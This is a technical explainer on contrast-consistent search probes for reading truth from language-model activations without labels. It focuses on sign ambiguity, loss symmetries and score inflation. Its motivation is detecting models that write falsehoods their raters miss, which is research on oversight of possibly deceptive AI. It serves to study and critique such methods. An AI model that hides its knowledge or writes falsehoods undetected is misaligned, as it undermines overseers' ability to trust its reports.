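# Which end means true: the sign ambiguity of contrast-consistent search probes

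## How contrast-consistent search works and what it leaves undecided

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for reading yes-or-no answers from a language model's internal state without training on correct answers. When a language model processes text, each layer computes a long vector of numbers called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations while the model itself stays fixed. Normally, someone first labels a set of statements as true or false, and the probe learns to tell the two groups of activations apart. CCS uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

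Contrast-consistent search does without labels because they can be wrong or missing. A model that imitates human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and a model that learns from human ratings may learn to write falsehoods that the raters fail to notice. Burns and colleagues start from both worries. Labels from the same people would carry the same errors into the probe. In the companion essay *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) describes a longer-term concern about future models whose claims no human can check. He argues that a method that never uses human judgement has no obvious point at which it must fail just because the questions have become too hard for people, so success on questions people can check is at least some evidence that it will work on questions they can't.

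Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give much the same motivation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested techniques including CCS on datasets where another feature was more prominent than truth, where nearly all the training examples were correct, or where some questions had no definite answer. No technique did reliably well on any of these. People still want a label-free method, and CCS remains one of the standard candidates, but it is far from a finished tool.

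### One question, step by step

The researcher first answers a yes-or-no question both ways, which gives a contrast pair. For the question "Are cats mammals?", which *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) also uses to explain the method, x+ is the text "Are cats mammals? Yes." and x− is "Are cats mammals? No." One of these is true and the other false, but the procedure doesn't record which. The researcher then does the same for several hundred other questions.

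Next, the model processes both texts, and the researcher saves the activation at the last token (a word or a fragment of one), usually from the last layer. The two activations for the cats question differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. The difference in the final word is easy to detect but useless, because a probe that picked it up would give the same answer to every question. Such a probe would still fit the logic perfectly, since exactly one text in every pair ends in "Yes".

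Mean-centring removes the effect of the final "Yes" or "No". The researcher averages all the x+ activations and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the x− activations with their own average. In a made-up example, a final "Yes" puts a text at +10 along some line in activation space and a final "No" puts it at −10, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. True and false "Yes" texts then sit at 11 and 9, and true and false "No" texts at −9 and −11. If half of the questions have the answer "Yes", the two averages are 10 and −10, and subtracting them leaves every true text at +1 and every false one at −1.

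Real activations are messier than this. A reviewer writing beneath Burns's essay points to later results suggesting that the subtraction sometimes leaves the word detectable. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which they describe as less essential.)

The probe itself is

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b),

where x now stands for the centred activation. The vector θ holds one weight for each number in the activation, and θ·x multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The bias b is a single number. The sigmoid σ squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1, so that a total of zero gives 0.5, a large positive total gives nearly 1 and a large negative total gives nearly 0. Geometrically, θ picks out a line through activation space, and p(x) depends on how far along that line a text lies. The intended reading of p(x) is the probability that the text x is true.

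Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two penalties small, on average over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (p(x+) + p(x−) − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. It penalises a probe that rates both answers as true, or both as false. Taken alone, though, it has a trivial solution, which is to give 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss removes that solution, because it gets small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. It too has a trivial solution if left alone (0 for everything), and there the consistency loss is large. Some possible outputs for the cats pair show how the two work together:

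| p("… Yes.") | p("… No.") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times without labels, each time from a random θ, and keep the run with the lowest loss.

The confidence term does more than block the 0.5 solution. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b, removing one term at a time. They used a variant of the confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. With only the confidence term, average accuracy on five datasets ranged from 81% to 100%. With only the consistency term, it fell to between 60% and 70%. Accuracy did not recover when they blocked the 0.5 solution by fixing the length of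 θ and removing the directions in which the training data do not vary. Their explanation is that the confidence term pulls θ towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and that the feature that differs between the two halves of a contrast pair often lies along one of these directions. This bears on which line CCS finds but does not help decide which direction along it means "true".

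With a trained probe in hand, the researcher has two estimates of the same thing: p(x+), the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and 1 − p(x−), the probability that the "No" text is false. Training makes them agree only roughly, so Burns and colleagues take the average:

p̃ = ½(p(x+) + 1 − p(x−))

If the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text about cats and 0.2 to the "No" text, p̃ is 0.85. That is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes".

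Fry and colleagues point out that each answer under this rule depends only on whether θ·(x+ − x−) is positive or negative. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x+) exceeds p(x−), and because the sigmoid is always increasing, that happens exactly when θ·(x+ − x−) is greater than zero. The bias cancels out. They also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the probe outputs for the encoder half of the model UnifiedQA looked far more confident than those for the decoder half, yet accuracy was 52.3% for the encoder and 97.8% for the decoder.

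### What the loss does not settle

The rule just given, by which a p̃ of 0.85 means "Yes", works only if high values mean true. Burns and colleagues briefly note that their loss does not specify whether they do. In the first two rows of the table above, one probe is right about cats and the other is exactly wrong, yet both have a loss of 0.01. Two probes can also give opposite answers with equal loss across a whole dataset.

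The line that θ picks out is the probe's axis, and the two ends of the line are its poles. The probe's orientation, or sign, is the choice of which pole means true. Training finds an axis but doesn't determine its orientation. Burns and colleagues scored each probe in both orientations and reported the better accuracy. In an appendix, they sketched a label-free alternative based on joining statements with "and". Canavan and colleagues still list the orientation as something that one has to determine separately for a completely unsupervised probe.

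A probe's axis can also track something other than truth. Schouten and Bloem looked at COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, and found that the most prominent contrast between the paired answers corresponded to whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. A probe that picks up this contrast has no correct orientation, because neither end means true. The question of sign arises only once there is some reason to think the axis is related to truth.

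### The original experiments

The results that made CCS well known date from 2022 and come from six models that are small by present standards: T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Burns and colleagues tested them on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, logical entailment, story endings, question answering and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (all 500 from COPA), with equal numbers for each answer, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. They used 8 to 13 phrasings for each dataset.

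CCS reached a mean accuracy of 71.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The main comparison was calibrated zero-shot prompting, which reached 67.2%. This method asks the model the question directly, compares the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, and shifts the threshold until half of the predictions fall on each side. A supervised probe, trained by logistic regression on the true labels and used as a ceiling, reached 83.7%. All three averages cover five models. They exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

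The four-point lead over prompting was uneven across models. CCS scored 82.1% on UnifiedQA but only 61.7% on GPT-J, and prompting did slightly better than CCS on RoBERTa. Another experiment gave stronger support to the original idea that a model's activations might hold a better answer than its output. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For UnifiedQA, the accuracy of prompting dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, they note that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may come from the unusual input rather than from the model imitating falsehoods.

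Every CCS figure here, including the 71.2% accuracy, assumes the better of the probe's two orientations. The test labels were used to choose which end of the axis means true.

### The plus sign is only a name

The plus in x+ marks only which of the two answers the researcher wrote down first, so it doesn't settle which end of the probe means true. In the prompts that Burns and colleagues wrote themselves, x+ ends in "yes" for the entailment dataset RTE, but in "negative" for IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews. For the news dataset AG News, it ends in "choice 1", which is no more affirmative than "choice 2".

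Naming (which text is called x+) and orientation (which end of the probe's scale means true) are separate conventions, and changing either one alone can reverse how p̃ should be read. The earlier probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes." and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No." With the "Yes" text as x+, p̃ is 0.85. Swapping the names changes p̃ to 0.15, but if high values mean true, the answer is still "Yes", because a low value now counts against "No". If high values mean false and the original names are kept, 0.85 means that cats are not mammals. The researcher knows the naming from having written the texts, but the orientation depends on the model's activations and the particular θ that training produced, so it can't be determined from the names.

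*Discovering Latent Knowledge Without Supervision*, a programmer's walk-through that borrows much of its code from the original authors, uses both conventions within a few lines. It handles the naming by counting an average below 0.5 as a positive review, because it puts the "negative" text first. It then handles the pole by computing the accuracy and keeping either that number or one minus it, whichever is larger. A programmer who got the naming backwards would never find out, because the last step would give the same accuracy either way.

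Writers can also easily overlook the sign ambiguity when describing CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) explains the method with the text "Cats are mammals. Yes." and describes the averaged score as an approximation to the model's belief in the statement, with high values indicating belief. The formula alone doesn't justify that reading, which also assumes that the high end of the score means true, because the loss doesn't determine which end does.

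At the end of training, the researcher can use the probe to sort questions into two groups. If training has worked, "Are cats mammals?" lands in one group and "Is 22+59=237?" in the other. Someone must still decide which group gets the answer "Yes" before the probe can be used to answer any question. This decision is a single bit that applies to the whole probe.

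## Why the loss cannot tell true from false

The loss does not determine which end of a probe means true, because reversing all of the probe's answers changes the loss very little, and often not at all. Of the two ways to reverse the answers, one is an exact symmetry of the loss that Burns and colleagues published, and the other is only an approximate symmetry. Reversing a linear probe's weights is the approximate one, so the published loss can differ slightly between a probe and its reverse, but this difference has nothing to do with truth.

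To keep the formulas short, write a for p(x+), the probability that the probe gives to the first text of a pair, and b for p(x−). The averaged score is then

p̃ = ½(a + 1 − b),

and the published loss for one pair is

(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)².

To avoid a clash of letters, β now stands for the probe's bias.

### Two ways to reverse every answer

Pair exchange gives each text the probability that its partner had, so (a, b) becomes (b, a). The complement flip replaces each probability by one minus itself, so (a, b) becomes (1 − a, 1 − b). Both turn p̃ into 1 − p̃:

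exchange: ½(b + 1 − a) = 1 − ½(a + 1 − b)

flip: ½((1 − a) + 1 − (1 − b)) = ½(1 − a + b) = 1 − ½(a + 1 − b)

A score of 0.85 becomes 0.15 either way, and every "Yes" becomes a "No". Only a score of exactly 0.5 stays where it is.

The exchange can't change the loss, because the sum and the minimum of two numbers don't depend on their order. The flip leaves the consistency term unchanged but can change the confidence term. In the consistency term, a + b − 1 becomes (1 − a) + (1 − b) − 1 = −(a + b − 1), and squaring removes the minus sign. In the confidence term, the smaller of 1 − a and 1 − b is 1 − max(a, b), so min(a, b)² becomes (1 − max(a, b))². These two values are equal only when a + b = 1.

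Subtracting one loss from the other gives the exact size of the gap:

loss after the flip − loss before it = (1 − a − b)(1 − |a − b|)

The second factor is never negative, so the flip lowers the published loss when the two probabilities add up to more than one and raises it when they add up to less. The gap is small when the probe is nearly consistent (first factor near zero) or very confident (second factor near zero).

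The probe from the cats example, which outputs 0.9 and 0.2, illustrates these points. The last column uses a corrected version of the loss, described in the next subsection.

| Outputs (a, b) | p̃ | Published loss | Symmetrised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 (original) | 0.85 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 0.2, 0.9 (exchanged) | 0.15 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
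| 0.1, 0.8 (flipped) | 0.15 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 0.8, 0.1 (exchanged and flipped) | 0.85 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

The probes in the first and last rows give the same answer about cats, with the same p̃, but their published losses are 0.05 and 0.02. The probes in the two middle rows both give the opposite answer, and again one has a loss of 0.05 and the other 0.02. So the published loss distinguishes between some of these probes, but only by whether their outputs are high or low overall, not by which answer they give.

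### The downward bias and its correction

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, trace the asymmetry to the confidence term, which is small when either output is near 0 but not when both are near 1. The published loss is therefore lower for a probe that calls both answers false than for one that calls both true. A probe that gives 0.1 to both answers has a loss of 0.65, while one that gives 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45, although the two are equally inconsistent and equally far from 0.5.

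Their illustration is a probe that has to give the same output k to every text. Its loss is

(2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1,

which is lowest at k = 0.4. The loss there is 0.2, compared with 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.4 at 0.6.

The same calculation works for a probe whose outputs for the two texts, a and b, differ by a fixed gap g. The published loss is then lowest when their midpoint is 0.4 + 0.1g. With a gap of 0.7, the best outputs are 0.82 and 0.12, slightly lower than the balanced 0.85 and 0.15. The best midpoint approaches 0.5 as the gap approaches one, so the downward bias shrinks as a probe becomes more confident.

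Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this bias, and replace the confidence term with

min(a, b, 1 − a, 1 − b)².

The flip turns a into 1 − a and 1 − a back into a, and does the same with b. The four numbers in the brackets only change places, so their minimum stays the same. With this symmetrised loss, the complement flip is an exact symmetry, as the exchange was already. The constant probe now does equally well at 0.4 and at 0.6. (Neither of these is 0.5. The correction makes low and high outputs equally cheap, but it doesn't make the middle the cheapest place to be.)

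The proof that the flip preserves the symmetrised loss is part of a more general lemma in the same appendix. The lemma shows that reversing the answers to any chosen questions leaves this loss unchanged, and reversing all of them gives the complement flip.

Researchers use both versions of the loss. Farquhar and colleagues use the symmetrised version in all their experiments, and Schouten and Bloem adopted it from them. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the published version. Canavan and colleagues' description of the confidence term also fits the published version, since they say the term is lowest when either activation is very negative along the probe direction. Two programs described as contrast-consistent search can therefore differ on whether the poles are exactly equivalent.

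### What reversing a linear probe does

The exchange and the flip are operations on outputs, but a researcher can only change the weights and the bias. Because the sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), replacing θ by −θ and β by −β carries out the flip, turning every p(x) into 1 − p(x). This keeps the same axis but swaps its two poles. Under the symmetrised loss, the original and reversed probes have exactly the same loss on any set of contrast pairs. Under the published loss, their losses differ by the average of (1 − a − b)(1 − |a − b|) over the pairs.

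No such recipe exists for the exchange, because a single set of new weights would have to give every x+ the value its own x− used to have, and every x− the value its x+ used to have. Swapping the names x+ and x− in every pair does swap a and b, but the loss remains the same function of θ and β, so training from the same starting point produces the same probe.

Reversing the weights does amount to an exchange in one special case, when θ·x+ and θ·x− are equal and opposite for every pair. Schouten and Bloem point out that a probe without a bias then has a consistency loss of zero. If the two values are 3 and −3, negating θ makes them −3 and 3. With a bias, negating θ and leaving β unchanged has the same effect. In this ideal case, the published loss is the same at both poles.

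Any difference between the poles must therefore come from pairs where the midpoint between θ·x+ and θ·x− isn't zero. Mean-centring makes these midpoints average zero over the training data. If they are also spread symmetrically around zero, regardless of how far apart the two texts in a pair are, the poles are again equivalent once the bias has adjusted. A difference can remain when the spread is lopsided, with a few midpoints far from zero on one side and many close to it on the other.

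A small invented dataset of six questions shows the effect. For two of them, θ·x is 4 for one text and 0 for the other, with a midpoint of 2. For the other four, the values are 1 and −3, with a midpoint of −1. In each group, the x+ text has the higher value for half of the questions, so θ·x averages zero over the x+ texts and over the x− texts, as mean-centring requires. With the best bias (about −0.5), the published loss is 0.169 per pair. Negating θ and choosing the best bias again (about −0.3) lowers it to 0.151. With θ negated, the first two questions have a low midpoint of −2, so the probe errs towards calling both answers to each of them false.

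This calculation never used the correct answer to any question. The loss depends only on where the midpoints lie and how far apart the two texts are, not on whether the text with the higher value is the true one. A lower loss at one pole is therefore no evidence that this pole means true.

This derivation from the formula shows that the published loss can be lower at one pole than at the other. The size of the difference depends on how lopsided real activations are, which only measurement can determine.

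### What settles the pole in a training run

The random starting point mostly determines where a run ends. Burns and colleagues start from a random vector of length one, which includes the bias as an extra entry because they append a 1 to every activation. Farquhar and colleagues draw the weights at random from a distribution centred on zero and start the bias at zero. As long as all directions are equally likely, every starting vector is as likely as its negative.

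Under the symmetrised loss, training runs that start from a vector and from its negative finish at opposite poles of the same axis. The loss is the same at θ and −θ, so its slope at −θ is the negative of its slope at θ. The first training step from −θ is therefore the negative of the first step from θ, and the same goes for every later step. AdamW, the optimiser in both papers, preserves this symmetry because it scales each step by the size of past slopes, which doesn't depend on their sign. Farquhar and colleagues also train on the entire dataset at every step, which removes the other common source of randomness. Under these conditions, each pole comes up in half of all runs on average.

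Fixing the random seed makes the probe's sign repeatable, but the sign is still arbitrary. A published program that always starts from seed 0 will always return the same sign for the same data, so users may come to assume that the high end means true by design.

Keeping the run with the lowest loss out of ten, as Burns and colleagues do, can strengthen this false impression. With the symmetrised loss, this rule favours neither pole. With the published loss, it can turn a tiny difference in loss into a nearly certain choice of pole. Suppose that all ten runs find the same axis, that each is equally likely to end at either pole, and that the loss is very slightly lower at one of them. The selected run will then be at that pole unless all ten runs end at the other, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. A researcher who repeats the procedure with new seeds would get the same sign almost every time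 and could easily mistake this stability for evidence about truth. This example is simplified, since real runs can also end on different axes.

How well the probes work depends heavily on the data. The research group EleutherAI, which developed an alternative to contrast-consistent search, describes the original method's effectiveness as highly variable across runs, datasets and models, and warns that finding a good probe may take many trials. Schouten and Bloem trained their probes from 30 starting points for each dataset. With activations from the answer token, accuracy on a dataset about which country a city is in was 99% for every start. On SNLI, which pairs descriptions of a picture with conclusions that may or may not follow, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

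These numbers describe the axis, after a correction of the sign. A probe that is right 99% of the time in one orientation is right 1% of the time in the other, so without a correction the results for cities would have jumped between 99% and 1% from seed to seed. (Some of the figures for harder datasets lie slightly below 50%. Taking the better orientation on the same test questions could not produce that, so the correction must have worked in some other way.)

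An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows the two kinds of variation. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They reported the results from all 50 starting points, not just the run with the lowest loss. Many of the resulting probes predicted the random word with 100% accuracy, but many others did not. The evaluation had already chosen the better sign for each probe, so this split can't come from differences in sign. Some starting points led to an axis for the added word and others to a different axis.

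### Testing the symmetry in code

A programmer can check an implementation in a few minutes. Swapping the two columns of outputs, for x+ and x−, must leave the loss unchanged under either version. Negating the weights and the bias must turn every output into one minus its old value. If the old and new outputs for a text don't add up to one, the bias most likely kept its sign. In the setup of Burns and colleagues, negating the entire vector also negates the bias, but many software libraries store the bias separately, which makes it easy to forget.

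The next step is to compare the loss before and after the negation. Under the symmetrised loss, the two values should be equal up to rounding error. Under the published loss, they should differ by the average of (1 − a − b)(1 − |a − b|), and checking for that difference is a stricter test than checking that the values are close.

However, this comparison can be misleading as a test of whether the published loss is lower at one pole. Training tends to push the bias down, because low outputs reduce the loss, and negating the probe pushes it up. The negated probe then has a higher loss because its bias no longer suits its orientation, which would happen at either pole. In the example with six questions, negating the first trained probe raises the loss from 0.169 to 0.217. Once the bias has adjusted, the loss falls to 0.151, below its original value. A fair test therefore continues training from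 the negated probe and compares the final losses. If the weights move a long way, training has found a different axis and the comparison no longer concerns the sign.

### Comparing and averaging several probes

Researchers often have many probes to compare, from different seeds, layers or datasets. The usual measure of whether two of them point the same way is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors,

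cos = θ₁·θ₂ / (|θ₁| |θ₂|),

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Two probes on the same axis with opposite signs have a cosine of −1, although they sort the questions into the same two groups. Take ten probes on one axis, with five pointing each way. The average cosine over all 45 pairs of probes is −0.11, which looks as if the probes had nothing in common. The average of the absolute values is 1.

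The absolute cosine is therefore the right measure for comparing axes. Schouten and Bloem use a more general version of it to study the effect of the confidence term. They compute the fraction of a probe's length that lies within the space of the first K principal components, which are the directions along which a dataset varies the most, in descending order. For K = 1, this is the absolute cosine with the first component. On IMDB film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone averaged above 0.5. With signed cosines, positive and negative values could have cancelled out and hidden this result.

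Probes with opposite signs cancel when averaged. If the ten weight vectors from the example have equal length, their average is the zero vector. Averaging the scores also fails, because a question with a p̃ of 0.85 from five probes and 0.15 from the other five ends up at 0.5. The remedy is to pick one probe as a reference and negate the weights and bias of any probe whose weight vector has a negative dot product with the reference's. The probes can then be averaged safely, but the sign of the average depends on the choice of reference, so it is still unknown which end means true.

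This works well only if the axes are close to each other. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, and the sign of such a small number is noise. Probes with nearly perpendicular weights may still have something in common, because activations contain a lot of overlapping information. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier work that built several different probes, all with low loss and high accuracy.

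It is often better to compare the probes' answers. Two probes agree on a question when both give a p̃ on the same side of 0.5. If they agree on fewer than half of the questions, one of them needs reversing. Agreement on 10% of questions therefore means the same as agreement on 90%, because in both cases the probes group most of the questions in the same way. If agreement is near 50%, there is no sensible way to align them.

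### Methods without a random start

Burns and colleagues also tried a simple alternative to contrast-consistent search that doesn't need a starting point. They took the difference between the two centred activations of each pair, found the first principal component of these differences, and sorted the questions by whether their differences fell above or below zero along it. The mean accuracy was 70.1%, about one point less than for contrast-consistent search.

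Principal components also have no inherent sign. The first one is the direction v along which the data have the greatest variance, and the variance along −v is identical because squaring removes the sign. A computer program chooses between the two by a numerical convention. Clustering the differences into two groups, which Farquhar and colleagues also tested, has the same problem because the algorithm numbers the groups arbitrarily. For all these methods, as for contrast-consistent search, Farquhar and colleagues had to decide separately which answer meant true and which meant false.

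Schouten and Bloem's contrastive eigenproblems address a weakness of the original loss. If the activations barely vary along a direction, all outputs are close to 0.5, which satisfies the consistency term even though the direction is uninformative. They argue that the two halves of a pair should cancel out relative to how much the activations vary along that direction. They compare the variation of the sums x+ + x− with that of the individual activations, and look for the direction in which summing reduces variation the most.

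One version takes the difference between these two amounts of variation. Let X+ be the table of all centred x+ activations, with one row per question, and X− the corresponding table for x−. After everything that cancels has dropped out, the problem is

(X+ᵀX− + X−ᵀX+) v = ν v.

The solutions v are called eigenvectors and the numbers ν their eigenvalues. The solution with the most negative ν is the vector of length one that makes the sum of (v·x+)(v·x−) over all pairs as negative as possible. A product is negative when the two texts fall on opposite sides of zero, and strongly negative when both are also far from zero, so the sum reflects both consistency and confidence. Negating v reverses the sign of both factors, so every product stays the same. The other version divides the two amounts of variation instead of subtracting them, and the sign of v cancels out of the ratio.

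These methods return the same axis every time. On datasets where contrast-consistent search was stable, both versions had almost exactly the same accuracy. On SNLI, where individual runs had varied widely, they reached 82% and 73%. They were also more accurate than the first principal component when Schouten and Bloem took the activations from the full stop after the answer. On the cities dataset, the first component of the differences had an accuracy of 51%, and the difference-based eigenproblem had 99%. The simpler method also captured the information, but in its second component, which had an accuracy of 97%.

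A researcher who keeps several eigenvectors has to determine the sign of each. In another experiment, Schouten and Bloem used statements that placed a city in the right or wrong country, with and without a negation. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the statement would be true without any negation, and the third by whether it contained a negation. The sign of each eigenvector can be flipped independently, which gives eight equally good solutions.

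Schouten and colleagues (2024) propose another objective, Contrast Consistent Reflection. It still relies on step-by-step training, but they report that it converges more stably than the original. Under this objective, x+ and x− should be mirror images of each other, so the loss is the average distance between x+ and the reflection of x−, which is (I − 2wwᵀ)x−. Here I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and w is a vector of length one perpendicular to the mirror. Because w appears only in the product wwᵀ, negating it doesn't change the loss, and the symmetry is exact here as well.

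The same paper includes a supervised method, mass-mean probing, that does determine the sign. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, so the resulting vector points towards true. Its direction comes from the labels, and swapping them would reverse the vector.

### Reducing many signs to one

Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 simple probes into an ensemble, hoping that some would track truth even if the most prominent one didn't. For the probes, they used either random directions or the leading principal components. Each direction has an arbitrary sign, so adding the probes' scores directly would make them cancel out.

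Their solution, consensus weighting, adds the probes one at a time. Each new probe labels the training set. If it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, it gets a weight of +1, and otherwise −1. Suppose the first probe labels questions 1, 2 and 3 "Yes" and questions 4 and 5 "No", while the second labels only question 4 "Yes". The two agree on one question out of five, so the second probe gets a weight of −1 and from then on counts as a "Yes" on every question except the fourth. The third probe is compared with the combined scores of the first two, and so on.

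The first probe's sign is arbitrary because there is no earlier probe to compare it with. If it had pointed the other way, the second probe would have agreed with it on four questions out of five and received a weight of +1. Except in exact ties, every later comparison would have been reversed too, and the final ensemble would have been the negative of the original. The signs of 128 probes can be combined in 2¹²⁸ ways. Consensus weighting reduces these to two, each the negative of the other.

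It can also get the relative signs wrong. A random direction may agree with the ensemble on 51% of a thousand examples, which is well within what chance would produce. The sign of its weight is then close to random, and a wrong choice early on affects later comparisons. Probes whose scores vary more also have more influence on the sum. Canavan and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling all the scores to the same variance, but this made performance worse on mathematics problems in which the prompt mentioned a professor who favoured one of two solutions.

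Probes can also agree with one another without tracking truth, since many directions can reflect the same prominent feature other than truth. The ensembles only partly overcame this. On a collection of political statements, where the prompt asked whether each was factually correct, every method except ensembles of principal components gave answers that followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness.

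Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the one remaining sign. They took the orientation with the higher AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one.

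## Choosing the sign by the better test score

The simplest way to settle the sign of a probe is to score it on labelled test questions in both orientations and report the higher number. Papers on contrast-consistent search usually do this. If the accuracy is A in one orientation, it is 1 − A in the other, so the reported number is

max(A, 1 − A) = 0.5 + |A − 0.5|.

The better of the two scores shows how far the probe's accuracy was from 50%, but not whether it was above or below. Burns and colleagues used this scoring "for simplicity" and applied it to each test set separately.

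*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) continues this practice in its CCS baseline. It trains CCS probes with the original settings and reports the highest accuracy across both orientations and the model's layers. The paper's own label-free method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that a language model can easily predict from one another, then trains or prompts the model with them.

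| Task | Test items | CCS, better sign and best layer | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution to a maths problem correct?) | 2,971 | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (is this answer correct or a misconception?) | 1,000 | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless?) | 933 | 53.0% | 68.0% |

Both choices favour CCS. ICM doesn't need a choice of sign, because its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned. CCS scored 10, 28 and 15 points below ICM even with help from the test labels, and the gaps could only have been wider without it.

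Canavan and colleagues gave each label-free probe the sign with the higher AUROC. They also helped CCS by using the layer at which it did best on ordinary GSM8K problems. In one of their tests, a probe had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. CCS and the other label-free methods never exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe that was trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, and got its sign from those labels, reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. Choosing the better sign for the label-free methods makes the paper's main finding, that they are unreliable, more convincing.

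In the original paper, the scoring rule favoured CCS, the new method, over prompting, the baseline. A prompted model answers in words, so its answers are scored as given. If it is right 45% of the time, it scores 45%, while a probe with the same accuracy has its answers reversed and scores 55%.

### What guessing scores under this rule

Consider a classifier that flips a coin for each of n test questions. Its accuracy A averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Under best-of-two scoring, the coin-flipper therefore averages about

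0.5 + 0.8 × 1/(2√n) = 0.5 + 0.4/√n.

For a probe that does no better than chance, choosing the sign with the better test score gives an expected accuracy of 0.52 with 400 test questions and 0.59 with 20. With a single question the accuracy is always 1, because one of the two signs must be right.

On the test sets of Burns and colleagues (400 questions each, 200 for COPA), guessing would have averaged about 52.1% when scored by the better sign. The extra two points hardly matter next to their result of 71.2%. The inflation also shrinks as a probe improves. A probe with a true accuracy of 71% will almost never score below 50% on 400 questions, so taking the maximum only corrects its sign when necessary.

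Choosing the sign by test score is more of a concern when accuracy is close to 50%. Random guessing has about a 2.6% chance of getting at least 55% of 400 questions right, and keeping the better of the two signs doubles this to 5.1%. A significance test that ignores this choice therefore gives a p-value half as large as it should be.

Choosing the best layer as well inflates the score further. If ten probes, one for each of ten layers, guessed at random and were each scored in both orientations on the 933 Alpaca test items, the best of the twenty scores would average about 53.1%. CCS scored 53.0%. The comparison is rough, because neighbouring layers give similar probes and the average depends on the number of layers, but 53.0% is hardly evidence that CCS found anything useful on Alpaca. The scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA are far too high to come from guessing.

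### Why random directions do better than guessing

Coin-flipping is too weak a baseline for judging a probe. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) scored CCS probes with random weights and no training. He used two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, the random probes had an average accuracy of 75%.

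Random probes average 75% only because the sign is chosen by test score. Without that choice they would average 50%, because every direction is as likely as its opposite and the two accuracies add up to 100%. The 75% average therefore means that the random probes were, on average, 25 points from 50% in either direction. As Roger explains, choosing whether to swap all the predictions extracts one bit of information from the test labels. The benefit doesn't shrink as the test set grows, though it would if each prediction were a coin flip.

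Unlike a coin-flipper's errors, a random direction's errors on different questions are not independent. Suppose the differences x+ − x−, which determine a probe's answers, cluster around some vector m when the answer is "Yes" and around −m when it is "No". Unless θ is exactly perpendicular to m, it will tend to put the "Yes" questions on one side of zero and the "No" questions on the other. The random choice of θ determines which side is which for the whole dataset.

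It may seem surprising that this works in a space with a thousand or more dimensions, where a random direction has only a tiny component along m. But it also has only a tiny component along everything else that varies between questions, and accuracy depends on the ratio between the two. In a simple model, the two answers are equally common and the remaining variation is bell-shaped and spread over many directions. The average best-of-two accuracy of a random direction on a large test set is then

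0.5 + arctan(r)/π,

where r² is the variance due to the difference between "Yes" and "No" questions, divided by all the remaining variance. The number of dimensions has dropped out. The formula gives 75% when r = 1, which means that the answer accounts for half of the total variance of the differences. If the answer accounts for a tenth, the formula gives 60%, and if it accounts for a hundredth, 53%.

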